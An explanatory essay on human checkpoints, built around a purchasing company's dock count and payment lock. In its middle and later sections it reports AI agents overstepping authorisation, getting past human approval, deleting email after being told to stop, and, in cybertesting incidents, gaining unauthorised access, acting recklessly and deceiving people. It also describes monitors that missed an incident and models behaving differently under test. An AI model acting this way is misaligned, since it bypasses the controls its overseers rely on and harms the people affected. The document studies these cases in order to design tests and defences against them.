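These figures come from the simplest standard model of a queue, known as M/M/1. It assumes that deliveries arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. Counting times also vary at random, with many short counts and a few very long ones. A single worker takes the deliveries in order, and none leaves uncounted. If λ deliveries arrive per hour and the worker can count μ, the average time at the dock, including the count, is

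W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the worker is busy | Average time at the dock | Average number of deliveries there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 11 |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 59 |
| 6 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The last column follows from Little's law. In almost any stable queue, the average number of items present equals the arrival rate times the average time each one stays.

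The wait rises so steeply because the worker cannot save up idle time. If no lorries arrive for half an hour, the worker loses time for three counts and cannot recover it when five lorries arrive together. Raising deliveries from 5.5 to 5.9 an hour would multiply the average wait by five, although a manager who sees the worker idle for 8% of the day at the current rate might think the dock has room for more.

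Waits at a real dock can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. Counting times probably vary less than the model assumes. If every count took exactly ten minutes, deliveries arriving at 5.5 an hour would spend about 65 minutes at the dock instead of two hours. But lorries often arrive together in the morning, which lengthens the queue. The model is therefore better for seeing how quickly delays grow near full capacity than for predicting the wait on a given day.

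### Ways to shorten the queue

At 5.5 arrivals an hour, adding a second worker who takes deliveries from the same queue cuts the average time at the dock from two hours to about 13 minutes. Each worker then spends less than half the time counting, so the company needs other work for them that they can drop when a lorry arrives.

Booking delivery slots may be cheaper. If one delivery arrived every eleven minutes and each count took ten, nobody would wait. Suppliers will not be that punctual, but even rough appointments reduce the bunching that causes most of the delay.

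Running other steps in parallel makes the wait matter less without shortening it. Agents can match the invoice and prepare the payment while the cartons are still on the dock. When a supplier allows 30 days to pay, as many do, a two-hour wait does not make the payment late. The main drawback may be that nobody can use the filters until the worker has counted them.

Sampling reduces the work itself, but how it affects the check depends on what the company samples. If workers count a random half of the deliveries, payments for the other half go out without a count, and the dock is no longer a chokepoint for them. If workers open a few cartons from every delivery, every payment still waits for a person, but the check is weaker. Suppose 200 filters should arrive in ten cartons and two of them contain only packing material. Workers who open three cartons at random will find at least one of the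 two about 53% of the time, with roughly a third of the work of opening all ten.

A company can also use risk to choose which deliveries a person checks, as Meta does with software changes. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta's system, RADAR, predicts how likely each change is to cause a serious failure. A language model then reads the change, and automated tests run before the system accepts it. Riskier changes go to a person.

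RADAR's limits depend on where a change comes from. It can accept a change from an approved AI routine without a person if the change falls in the less risky half of all changes. For an employee's change, the default limit is the safest 5%. Each AI routine needs 60 days without a serious failure and has a daily cap. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The median review took 35% less time than a human one.

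Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and serious failures were a fiftieth as common among them. Much of this difference would exist even if RADAR's review did nothing, because the system selects changes that already look safe. The figures are good evidence that a company can take easy cases away from its human reviewers at very large scale, but weak evidence that software reviews the same change better than a person.

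A purchasing company that copied this scheme would need to be careful with the 60-day rule, because faulty software often fails noticeably, but a short delivery that nobody counts may go unnoticed until the next stocktake. A supplier should earn an exemption only through deliveries that workers have counted, and workers should keep counting some of its deliveries afterwards.

### Comparing the cost with the benefit

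A human step is worth keeping if

expected loss × extra share caught > cost of review + cost of delay.

The expected loss is the average amount the company would lose per payment to errors and fraud if nobody checked anything. If it lost one $6,000 payment in every 120, the expected loss would be $50 per payment. The extra share includes only what the step catches and every other check would miss, so it can be far smaller than the step's catch rate.

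The table uses the $50 figure and catch rates from Anthropic's trial of approval prompts. These rates are for dangerous coding commands, so the dollar amounts illustrate the method and do not predict what a purchasing company would save.

| Step | Extra share caught | Worth per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check with no human review | 89% | $44.50 |
| Human review with no automated check | 13.6% | $6.80 |
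| Human review added to the automated check | 0.57% | $0.28 |
| Independent count added to the automated check, if it catches 60% of what the check misses | 6.6% | $3.30 |

The same reviewers are worth $6.80 per payment on their own but 28 cents when they work after the automated check, because the check has already blocked almost everything they would have caught. At an assumed labour cost of $24 an hour, 28 cents pays for about 40 seconds of a reviewer's time.

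A ten-minute count costs $4 at the same rate, so a count worth $3.30 fails the test even before the company allows for delay. But the borrowed rate probably makes the automated check look too effective, because software that reads only orders and invoices cannot find a shortage that appears in neither. If short deliveries account for $10 of the $50 and a careful count finds 90% of them, the count is worth $9, well above its $4 cost. The company should therefore estimate its losses by type and ask which check could find each one, because an average catch rate does not show these differences.

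Delay can reverse the answer again. When a worker is busy, an extra delivery also holds up the deliveries behind it. In the M/M/1 model, adding one delivery creates about 1.5 hours of waiting and counting time across the whole queue when 4 arrive per hour, and 24 hours when 5.5 arrive. If each hour a delivery spends at the dock costs 50 cents, the delay costs 75 cents in the first case and $12 in the second. A count worth $9 is then worth doing at the quiet dock, where it costs $4.75 in total, but not at the busy one, where it costs $16. A second worker would cut the 24 hours to about 20 minutes, which would make the count worth doing at the busy dock too, provided both workers had other useful work between deliveries.

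The test can also help decide which deliveries to count. If losses are proportional to the size of the payment, a count worth $9 on a $6,000 payment is worth only its $4 in wages on a payment of about $2,700, and less than that on smaller payments. Counting a random half of all deliveries relieves the queue, but it doesn't single out the counts that cost more than they are worth, so it halves the benefit along with the wages.

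An average also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. Losing $6,000 on one payment in 120 and losing $5 million on one in 100,000 both average $50 per payment, but a small company would survive the first loss and not the second. For losses that could close the business, a company should care more about the worst case than the average, much as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their expected loss. The estimate is also least reliable for these losses, since the company may never have had one.

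### What approval has cost in software development

Software companies have the most data on the cost of human review, although none of the studies below randomly assigned teams to work with or without it.

Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check ship about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. If approval prompts caused the whole difference, the other teams would be shipping a fifth less than they could without them. But the teams that switched may have been more enthusiastic users of AI, and Anthropic gives no breakdown that would rule this out. The number of code changes is also a poor measure of their value.

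The queueing problem is clear in data that *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites from Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering work. Among more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%. If review time means how long a request stays open, Little's law implies that almost four times as many requests were open at once. The average request was also 154% larger, and bug counts rose by 9%.

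Companies do not always let the queue grow. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the company had nearly reached the goal, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. Human reviewers also became more and more likely to approve requests without comment.

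Developers did not reverse more changes or make more fixes after merging. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, or the automated review may have made up for what people stopped catching. The damage may also take longer to show, as it might with a security flaw or code that nobody understands. He and colleagues treat the site as unusually favourable to AI, so other companies should not expect the same results. The study still shows how a checkpoint can fade without anyone deciding to remove it. The company counted merged requests, which measured the extra speed but not the loss of human review.

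Research on older approval procedures is more discouraging. Many companies require a change advisory board, a group outside the development team, to approve changes to live systems. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found in 2019 that such approvals slowed delivery, and found no evidence that they reduced the share of changes that failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which reported the same pattern.

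DORA also found support for the idea that slow approvals can increase risk because teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are harder to check and more likely to fail. Purchasing agents could likewise combine small orders into a few huge ones to avoid the queue at the dock. Each count would then take longer and hold up more money.

These findings are correlations, and a company with fragile systems may be more likely both to have failures and to set up a board. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has some direct evidence on what boards do. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021), the FCA found that boards at financial firms approved more than 90% of the major changes it reviewed from 2019, and some boards had not rejected any. Teams may have dropped or fixed bad proposals before a meeting, though. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones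 to cause an incident. The FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes, so the evidence does not support abandoning control altogether.

DORA recommends review by a colleague who knows the work, with automated tests before and after each change. For a purchasing company, this would mean leaving the count to someone at the dock instead of sending a weekly list of payments to a committee.

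### Amazon's "controlled friction"

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. During a six-hour outage, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. Amazon would therefore introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. Fortune (2026) reported that the measures included having more senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes.

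Accounts differ on how far AI caused the incidents. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents over several months, but the later one did not. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

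Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, so it is unclear whether the reported rule ever took effect. In a separate statement about an AWS service interruption, Amazon did say it had added mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Treadwell's plan, as reported, applied only to the most critical systems, so it was narrower than the approval boards that DORA criticises. Limiting it this way is sensible on the value test, because an outage in those systems is very expensive. But on Amazon's account of the AI-related incident, a senior engineer who relied on the same wiki would probably have given the same bad advice. The sign-off would have helped only if that engineer knew the wiki page was out of date or checked the live system.

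Amazon said in its statement that its systems let one engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. This suggests another remedy, which is to limit how far a single change can spread. Such a limit reduces the expected loss from every mistake, including those a reviewer would miss, and takes no reviewer time once in place. Amazon has published no figures on what the extra friction cost or prevented.

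### Why a company might drop a worthwhile check

The value test assumes that whoever pays for the check also bears the losses. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which this assumption often fails. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time, experience, and how long people must wait to see the outcome.

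As the first cost falls, the gap widens between the work agents can do and the work people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the measurability gap. The two costs also divide work into four zones, shown here with examples from purchasing.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial zone": matching an invoice with an order | "Runaway risk zone": judging whether a supplier will still be reliable in five years |
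| Hard to automate | "Human artisan zone": unpacking mixed cartons | "Pure tacit zone": keeping a supplier's goodwill |

The danger is in the runaway risk zone, where, for example, an agent can produce a convincing five-year supplier forecast in a minute, but the company will not learn for years whether it was right. The company gets the saving immediately, while the cost of a bad forecast comes later and may fall on somebody else. Catalini and colleagues call this hidden cost to others a "Trojan Horse" externality. Because of it, a company can rationally use unverified work even when society would be better off if somebody checked it.

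Unlike short deliveries, poor-quality filters can harm people outside the company. Suppose the company installs the filters in schools, and testing them costs $4 per delivery and prevents $9 of harm on average. If $7 of that harm would fall on pupils who breathe dirtier air, the company saves $4 by dropping the test and loses only $2. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that make companies pay for such harm. The company would then lose the full $9 by dropping the test, so it would have a financial reason to keep it.

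Catalini and colleagues, like the World Economic Forum, expect capable reviewers to become scarcer as automation removes the work people learn from. Meanwhile, experienced staff record their knowledge in forms that train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots.

Their conclusion that human oversight becomes unstable depends on verification staying expensive, but some kinds of checking get cheaper. A scale can weigh a carton in seconds, and software tests can run thousands of times a day without a person. The argument is strongest where only time or expert judgement can reveal an error, and much weaker for counting identical objects. The theory explains why companies might check too little, but does not estimate how much checking they have dropped.

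### How human effort grows with the amount of work

Liang asks whether better agents will eventually make human effort a negligible part of large projects. The model treats a task as E separate decisions. A fraction ν of them is novel, meaning the agent cannot reliably infer what the person wants, so the person must explain. People also spend time on verifying the work, correcting errors and dividing the task into parts. If each of these takes a fixed average amount of time per decision, total human effort is

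H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of verification, correction and division. Twice as large a task then takes twice as much human effort. A better agent reduces the amount per decision, but effort stays proportional to the size of the task unless all four terms reach zero.

Liang measures human effort in simulations using a unit equal to the effort of explaining one novel decision. When 30% of decisions were novel, an ordinary agent required 0.84 units of human effort per decision, and a more accurate agent that corrected most of its own mistakes required 0.36, a saving of more than half. Effort also rose in proportion to task size, but this was bound to happen because the model adds effort for every decision. Liang acknowledges that this result mostly reflects how the model counts effort and does not present it as a law of nature.

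Even if it is correct, "proportional" can mean very little work. The model includes a rule for how often a person must check a long workflow. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the company wants at least an 80% chance that no error has occurred between checkpoints, a person must check every

log 0.8 ÷ log p

steps, rounded down. This is every 22 steps for an agent that is right 99% of the time and every 223 steps for one that is right 99.9% of the time. A workflow of 1,000 steps needs about 45 checkpoints with the first agent and about 4 with the second. Liang describes the need for checkpoints as falling only slowly with capability, but by this formula each tenfold cut in the error rate makes them about ten times rarer.

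Several of the assumptions could also fail. An agent that learned a person's preferences during a task would need fewer explanations as it went on, and automatic tests could take over much of the verification. The model also excludes physical work, which adds to the total. A person who no longer had to explain orders might still have to count every delivery.

At the dock, how much the work grows with the number of deliveries depends on what the company wants from the count. If it wants to estimate how often suppliers send too little, it needs about the same number of counts whether 5,000 or 50,000 deliveries arrive in a year, because the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on the size of the sample. If it wants to catch every short delivery before paying for it, it has to check every delivery, so the work doubles when the number of deliveries doubles.

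## Testing whether agents and people go around it

A dock count protects only the payments that are held until the count is done. Suppose workers find 90% of short deliveries when they count, but a third of payments are made without a count. If shortages are equally common in counted and uncounted deliveries, the company catches only 60% of them. An agent could cause this gap by finding a way to pay without a count, and the company could cause it by exempting too many payments. A worker who signs without counting also lets shortages through, but the records still show a count.

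### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that in 19.2% of 6,864 runs of everyday tasks in areas such as office work, shopping and finance, agents did something their users had not authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, agent software and reasoning setting.

The researchers based the 286 tasks on 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But they looked only for particular unauthorised actions in each task and would have missed others. They also left those actions technically possible, to see whether agents would hold back without a barrier. The result is therefore closer to what a company might see if it only told its agents to wait for the count than if it used a payment lock.

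In the detailed results, agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they finished the task, so a company can't assume that its agents stayed within their authority just because the filters arrived and the supplier was paid. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the task contained hostile instructions (17.6%). A test should therefore include an impatient supplier and an absent dock worker as well as a simulated attack. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

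Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they asked their user a question before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the whole difference. The difference is still a good reason to give purchasing agents an easy way to reach a person, although asking didn't prevent all overstepping.

Approval steps do not reliably stop agents either. In the digital wallet test by Breckenridge and colleagues, nine of ten models got past human approval at least once in 20 runs without being prompted to. The tenth, Claude Opus 5.5, never did, but a model that gets past approval in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of not doing so in any of 20 runs. More capable models were not consistently better or worse, so a company that changes models has to test again.

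### An instruction lost in a large inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison quotes her as telling it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. She told it three times in about two minutes to stop, but it carried on until she got to her computer.

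Yue said the agent lost the instruction when the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to make room. The agent had followed the same instruction on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to require compaction. She was not certain that this fully explained what happened. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed one.

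The agent later told Yue that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This is weak evidence against her explanation that the agent had lost the instruction, because she had just repeated it by asking whether the agent remembered being told not to act without her approval.

The rule failed because it existed only in text that the agent's software could shorten. If the email service had refused deletions until Yue approved them, losing the instruction would have done little harm. The case also shows the limits of a small test. A purchasing agent that waits for approval with five test invoices may not wait at the end of the month with 500.

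### Intent, recklessness or poor design

A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. The report says a human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt, which was to add malicious code to a public software project.

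AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. Neely (2026) concludes in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* that approvers need information that does not come from the agent. The reviewer in this case could examine the proposed code, which is much better evidence than an agent's description of it.

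In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

The remedy depends on why agents go around the step. If the task was badly designed, clearer instructions and better settings may be enough. A reckless model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm, so clearer instructions may help only sometimes. A model that deliberately works against its overseers might ignore the instructions altogether.

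Poor design played a part in every case. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also did not state which systems it was allowed to attack. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some of its runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so AISI does not think the faulty description fully explains what happened.

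In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned in that they were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It said it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs.

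Experiments support this change of view for one model. Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. But Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it. How well clear limits work may therefore depend on the model.

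There is less evidence of intent to escape control. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. The AISI incident is harder to explain as mere recklessness because it involved deceiving people. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

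But deceiving someone to finish a task is different from wanting to be free of oversight. AISI regards the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task and cannot say when the agent knew its actions were real. Written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to what a model intends. The Record reports that AISI found signs of deception in the model's written reasoning, but also that Anthropic's own research has often found such reasoning inaccurate.

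Recklessness is probably the best single explanation for the AISI and Anthropic incidents, though poor design made them possible. Poor design alone is enough to explain Yue's case. For a purchasing company, the payment lock has to hold whichever explanation is right. The cause matters more afterwards, when someone must decide whether to rewrite an instruction, change the model or remove one of the agent's tools.

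### Users who switch the prompts off

People often avoid checkpoints openly. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

The product offers both options, so these users were not breaking a rule. The 62% includes people who used one of them only once, and some may have been working where a mistake could do little damage. The figures show how readily people give up a check that interrupts them, but they do not measure how much harm followed.

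Exemptions can also be much broader than they look. Among active users of the command-line version in June 2026, 5% had a rule that allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules that looked narrower, such as allowing any Python program, but had essentially the same effect. Almost half of users had therefore effectively removed the check, but a company that counted only the first group would have put the figure at 5%.

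The purchasing company could make the same mistake with an exemption for "office supplies". Someone should test an exemption by working out the largest and strangest payment that would fit it. If an agent could describe $6,000 of air filters as office supplies, the exemption removes the count for filters too.

### Nurses and barcode scanners

Hospitals have a closer equivalent of the dock count. Before giving a medicine, a nurse scans a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the package, and software compares both with the prescription. The scan links the record to a particular patient and package, much as the count links a payment to particular cartons. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* cites evidence that scanning reduces errors in giving medicines by up to 54%.

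Nurses often work around barcode checks on medicines. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied five US hospitals and identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause. According to the software's logs, nurses overrode an alert or went without a scan for 10.3% of medicines.

The figure was far higher when researchers watched nurses at work. Nurses in four Dutch hospitals used at least one workaround in 62.7% of the 5,793 medicine administrations analysed in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020). Nurses departed from the rules in more than half of the observations in a smaller Norwegian study, described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021).

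The 10.3% and 62.7% figures come from different hospitals and use different definitions, so they aren't directly comparable. But logs also can't detect some workarounds. Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, clipboards and nurses' belt rings. When a nurse scans one of these copies, the software records a correct scan. Only someone watching the nurse would notice that nobody had confirmed which patient was in the bed.

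Workload appears to matter a great deal. In the Dutch hospitals, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients as when each had five or fewer. If nurses with fewer patients used a workaround half the time, this would mean that nurses with more patients used one about 85% of the time. Workarounds were also more common in the evening than in the morning. The nurses' experience made no significant difference, which suggests that more training would not solve the problem.

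Faulty equipment is another common cause of workarounds. Koppel and colleagues list torn labels, missing wristbands, failing batteries and unreliable wireless connections. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes a children's ward where wristband printers often failed and staff borrowed the scanning laptops for other work. A nurse whose scanner doesn't work still has a patient who needs medicine, so some workarounds are sensible.

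Workarounds are still a warning sign. In the same Dutch data, the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when there was a workaround (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*). The workaround may not have caused the error, because a rushed nurse might be more likely both to skip a scan and to make a mistake.

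Telling staff a target does not guarantee that they will meet it. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) describes a unit that wanted every nurse to scan at least 95% of the time. Compliance was only 58%, 33% and 50% in the first three months of 2024.

At the loading dock, the official procedure therefore has to be easier than avoiding it. The company should keep a spare phone charged and give workers a "cannot count" button, with a field for entering a reason such as wet cartons or no free worker. The payment would stay on hold, and the company would learn why the step was failing. Without that button, the only quick options for a worker facing an angry driver are to invent a count or leave the delivery unrecorded.

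### When the person does not know what they are approving

A person can carry out a physical check without verifying anything. A nurse who scans a copied barcode on a door frame, for example, learns nothing about the patient. Koppel and colleagues also describe nurses who were meant to double-check a high-risk medicine but confirmed it without looking at it.

Someone who doesn't know what their act authorises is an even weaker safeguard. Suppose a purchasing agent hires a temporary worker and says only that the job is to confirm that a lorry has arrived, when the confirmation also releases $6,000. A person would have acted at the dock and left a record. But even an honest, careful worker would have no reason to refuse, because they wouldn't know to count the goods or that they were approving a payment.

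The AISI incident was similar in that agents in the exercise tried to get real people to run harmful code without understanding what it was. The attempts failed, but none of those people worked for the agents. A paid worker might be easier to mislead, since people usually assume that whoever pays them has a right to give the instruction.

Registered phones and fingerprint checks would keep a stranger from approving a payment, but they don't ensure that an authorised employee understands the step. If an agent gives the dock staff a daily task list that includes "confirm receipt of order 187", a new employee may think they are only recording that a pallet came. The approval screen should show the consequence, for example "This count will release $6,000 to Northside Filters." The worker should get their instructions and pay from someone other than the agents, and should lose nothing by refusing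 to approve.

Agents could still hire people to unpack cartons or move pallets, as long as the company makes sure that such work never counts as the approval.

In a few minutes on an ordinary day, a supervisor can test whether the dock staff understand their role by asking each worker what happens when they approve a count and what would make them refuse. If a worker answers "it clears the delivery off my screen", they have learned to press the button, but their approval is not yet a check.

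### How a company removes its own step

Removing a checkpoint gradually is harder to notice than abolishing it in a single decision. Suppose the purchasing manager has a target of paying suppliers within five days, and a rival attracts the best suppliers by paying in two. The manager exempts three trusted suppliers from the dock count, then all payments under $1,000. Next, the company lets payments go out after 48 hours even if no count has arrived. With fewer counts to do, the dock loses a worker. The remaining staff fall behind, so more payments pass the 48-hour limit and go out without a count.

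Each decision has a reasonable explanation, and the official figures may stay excellent. If the company reports the share of required counts that workers completed, it can reach 100% by requiring fewer counts. It should instead report the share of its spending on goods that was backed by a count. If it buys $1.2 million of goods a month and exempts $540,000 of those payments from counts, that share is 55%, even if workers complete every required count.

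Human review gradually declined in much the same way at the software company that set out to double its engineers' output. Staffing decisions may have the same effect, as on the Dutch wards where each nurse had six or more patients.

Removing a human step is sometimes right. When Anthropic made its automated check the default in Claude Code, it had results from a trial in which the check far outperformed people. A company that replaces a human check based on that kind of evidence is in a much better position than one whose human check has gradually weakened without anyone noticing.

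Competition can favour a control if customers can compare results. In the same announcement, Anthropic advertised that no hostile instructions had succeeded against its latest models in an outside test, while 5.83% had succeeded against a rival product from OpenAI. Buyers of air filters have no such figure for how carefully a company checks its invoices, so the pressure at the dock is mostly towards speed. The manager with the five-day target should therefore not be able to add exemptions alone.

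### A test plan

Somebody outside purchasing should run the tests, and the agents should have no access to the plan or the results. The tester should test agents in a copy of the purchasing system that cannot reach the bank, and should try to connect to the bank from the copy to confirm that it can't, because Anthropic's four incidents happened in test environments that were supposed to be offline.

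#### Planted errors and planted obstacles

Sending deliveries that are deliberately missing items to the dock shows whether workers count. Agents need a different test, in which the lock blocks a task they are trying to finish. In the test copy, an invoice is overdue, the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries, and no count has arrived. The tester records whether the agent waits, asks a person or tries to pay anyway. Some runs should include a very large number of invoices, because Yue's instruction survived only in the small inbox.

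As with the digital wallet, 20 clean runs are weak evidence. It takes about 60 clean runs to rule out a bypass rate above 5%, and about 300 to rule out one above 1%. Runs in a test copy take few resources, so there is no good reason to stop at 20.

Even 300 test runs without a bypass would not show whether agents go around the step in real use, because they may behave differently in a test. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. An agent that suspects a test might behave either worse or better than it would in the real system.

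The tester should record attempts to go around the human check separately from successes. Even when the lock blocks an attempt, the agent's instructions have failed to prevent it, and another route might have been open. If an attempt succeeds, the company has to close that route before the agent handles real money again.

The company also needs to plant errors to test the managers who approve payments. As in Anthropic's trial of approval prompts, it could show a manager a false request, such as one with the wrong payee, and make sure approving it does no damage.

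#### Matching payments with approvals

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events and explaining every difference. The company should start from the bank's records, as it did when it mapped its payment routes, then look for the approval behind each payment.

| What the comparison shows | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| A payment with no approval | Money can leave by a route that bypasses the lock |
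| Two payments for one count | The system accepts the same approval twice |
| A count signed before the delivery arrived | A worker signed without counting |
| A count by someone who was off shift | The rota is wrong, or someone else can use the phone |
| A bank account that differs from the one on file | Someone changed the details without a check |
| A count with no payment | An invoice is late, or the supplier has not sent one |

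Simple software can do this every day. AISI's incident began on 25 July, and its security team noticed it on 28 July because of unusual network traffic. If a company makes ten $6,000 payments a day, a fault that released every payment could cost it $300,000 in a five-day week, but only about $60,000 if the company found the fault the same day.

Reconciliation cannot detect a valid approval from someone who skipped the check. The record looks perfect when a nurse scans a barcode on a door frame, or when a dock worker copies the number printed on a carton instead of counting. For this reason, Koppel and colleagues combined override logs with observation, interviews and staff meetings. The company can recount a few deliveries and watch a few counts, then compare the results with the signed records.

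#### Looking for outcomes reached without the step

A bank payment is only one way for the company to lose money. An agent could also give a supplier a credit, return goods without getting a refund or commit the company to a debt that falls due next year. None of these would appear in a comparison of payments and counts.

The company therefore needs a separate check that starts from what has changed, whether or not anyone asked for approval. Zhang and colleagues do this in their test environment, where software compares the files' final state with their starting state. At a company, an accountant can compare stock, supplier balances and contracts at the start and end of a month, then ask what caused each change. Suppliers' own statements are especially useful because they come from outside the company.

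The search should include places where nobody expects a problem. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed some records of other tests with internet access, and one of those records contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases that were similarly severe or worse.

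Using the agent's explanation to decide what to check is also risky. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. An accountant who finds an unexplained $4,000 credit should ask the supplier about it before reading the agent's explanation.

#### A date for reviewing the step

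AISI had judged that giving agents internet access during tests was an acceptable risk. It says it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. The decision may have been reasonable at the time, but nothing required anyone to review it.

The company should set a date for reviewing the dock count and name the person responsible. Some events should bring the review forward, such as a new model, a new tool for the agents, a large rise in deliveries or any payment that bypassed the lock. If nobody holds the review, the payment lock should stay in place and the exemptions should expire, which gives busy managers a reason to attend.

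### The plan at the dock

For a company with about 50 deliveries a week, the plan might look like this:

| Test | How often | Who does it | What requires action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents face an overdue invoice with no count, in the test copy | 60 runs each quarter and after every change of model | An outside tester | Any payment that leaves, or repeated attempts |
| A delivery arrives with filters missing | Once a week, on varying days | A supervisor outside purchasing | Two misses in a row |
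| Software compares bank payments with signed counts | Every day | Finance, on a system the agents cannot change | Any payment without an approval or a listed exemption |
| Someone watches or repeats a few counts | Five a month | A second dock worker | A signed count that nobody made |
| An accountant compares stock, credits and supplier balances | Every month | Finance | Any change that nobody can explain |
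| Managers review the results and every exemption | Every six months | A director with no payment-speed target | A fall in the share of money that had a count behind it |

Suppose the first quarter produces these results. In 60 test runs, an agent tried three times to pay without a count, and the lock blocked each attempt. Workers found 11 of 13 planted shortages, and both misses were on a Friday. The bank listed 700 payments, of which three had neither an approval nor an exemption. All three were direct debits that someone had set up in February to pay a freight company. Exempt payments rose from 4% to 15% of spending on goods.

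The three direct debits are the most urgent problem, even if the freight company was owed the full amount, because they show that money can leave without passing the lock. The company should cancel the direct debit arrangement and ask the bank to refuse new ones. It would not have found the debits by checking only the signed counts.

The agents' three attempts are less urgent because none succeeded. Three attempts in 60 runs is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 14%, so the company should not report the rate as exactly 5%. The tester should read those three runs to see what the agent was trying to finish. If the threat of lost deliveries prompted all three, a quick way to reach the purchasing manager might prevent most such attempts.

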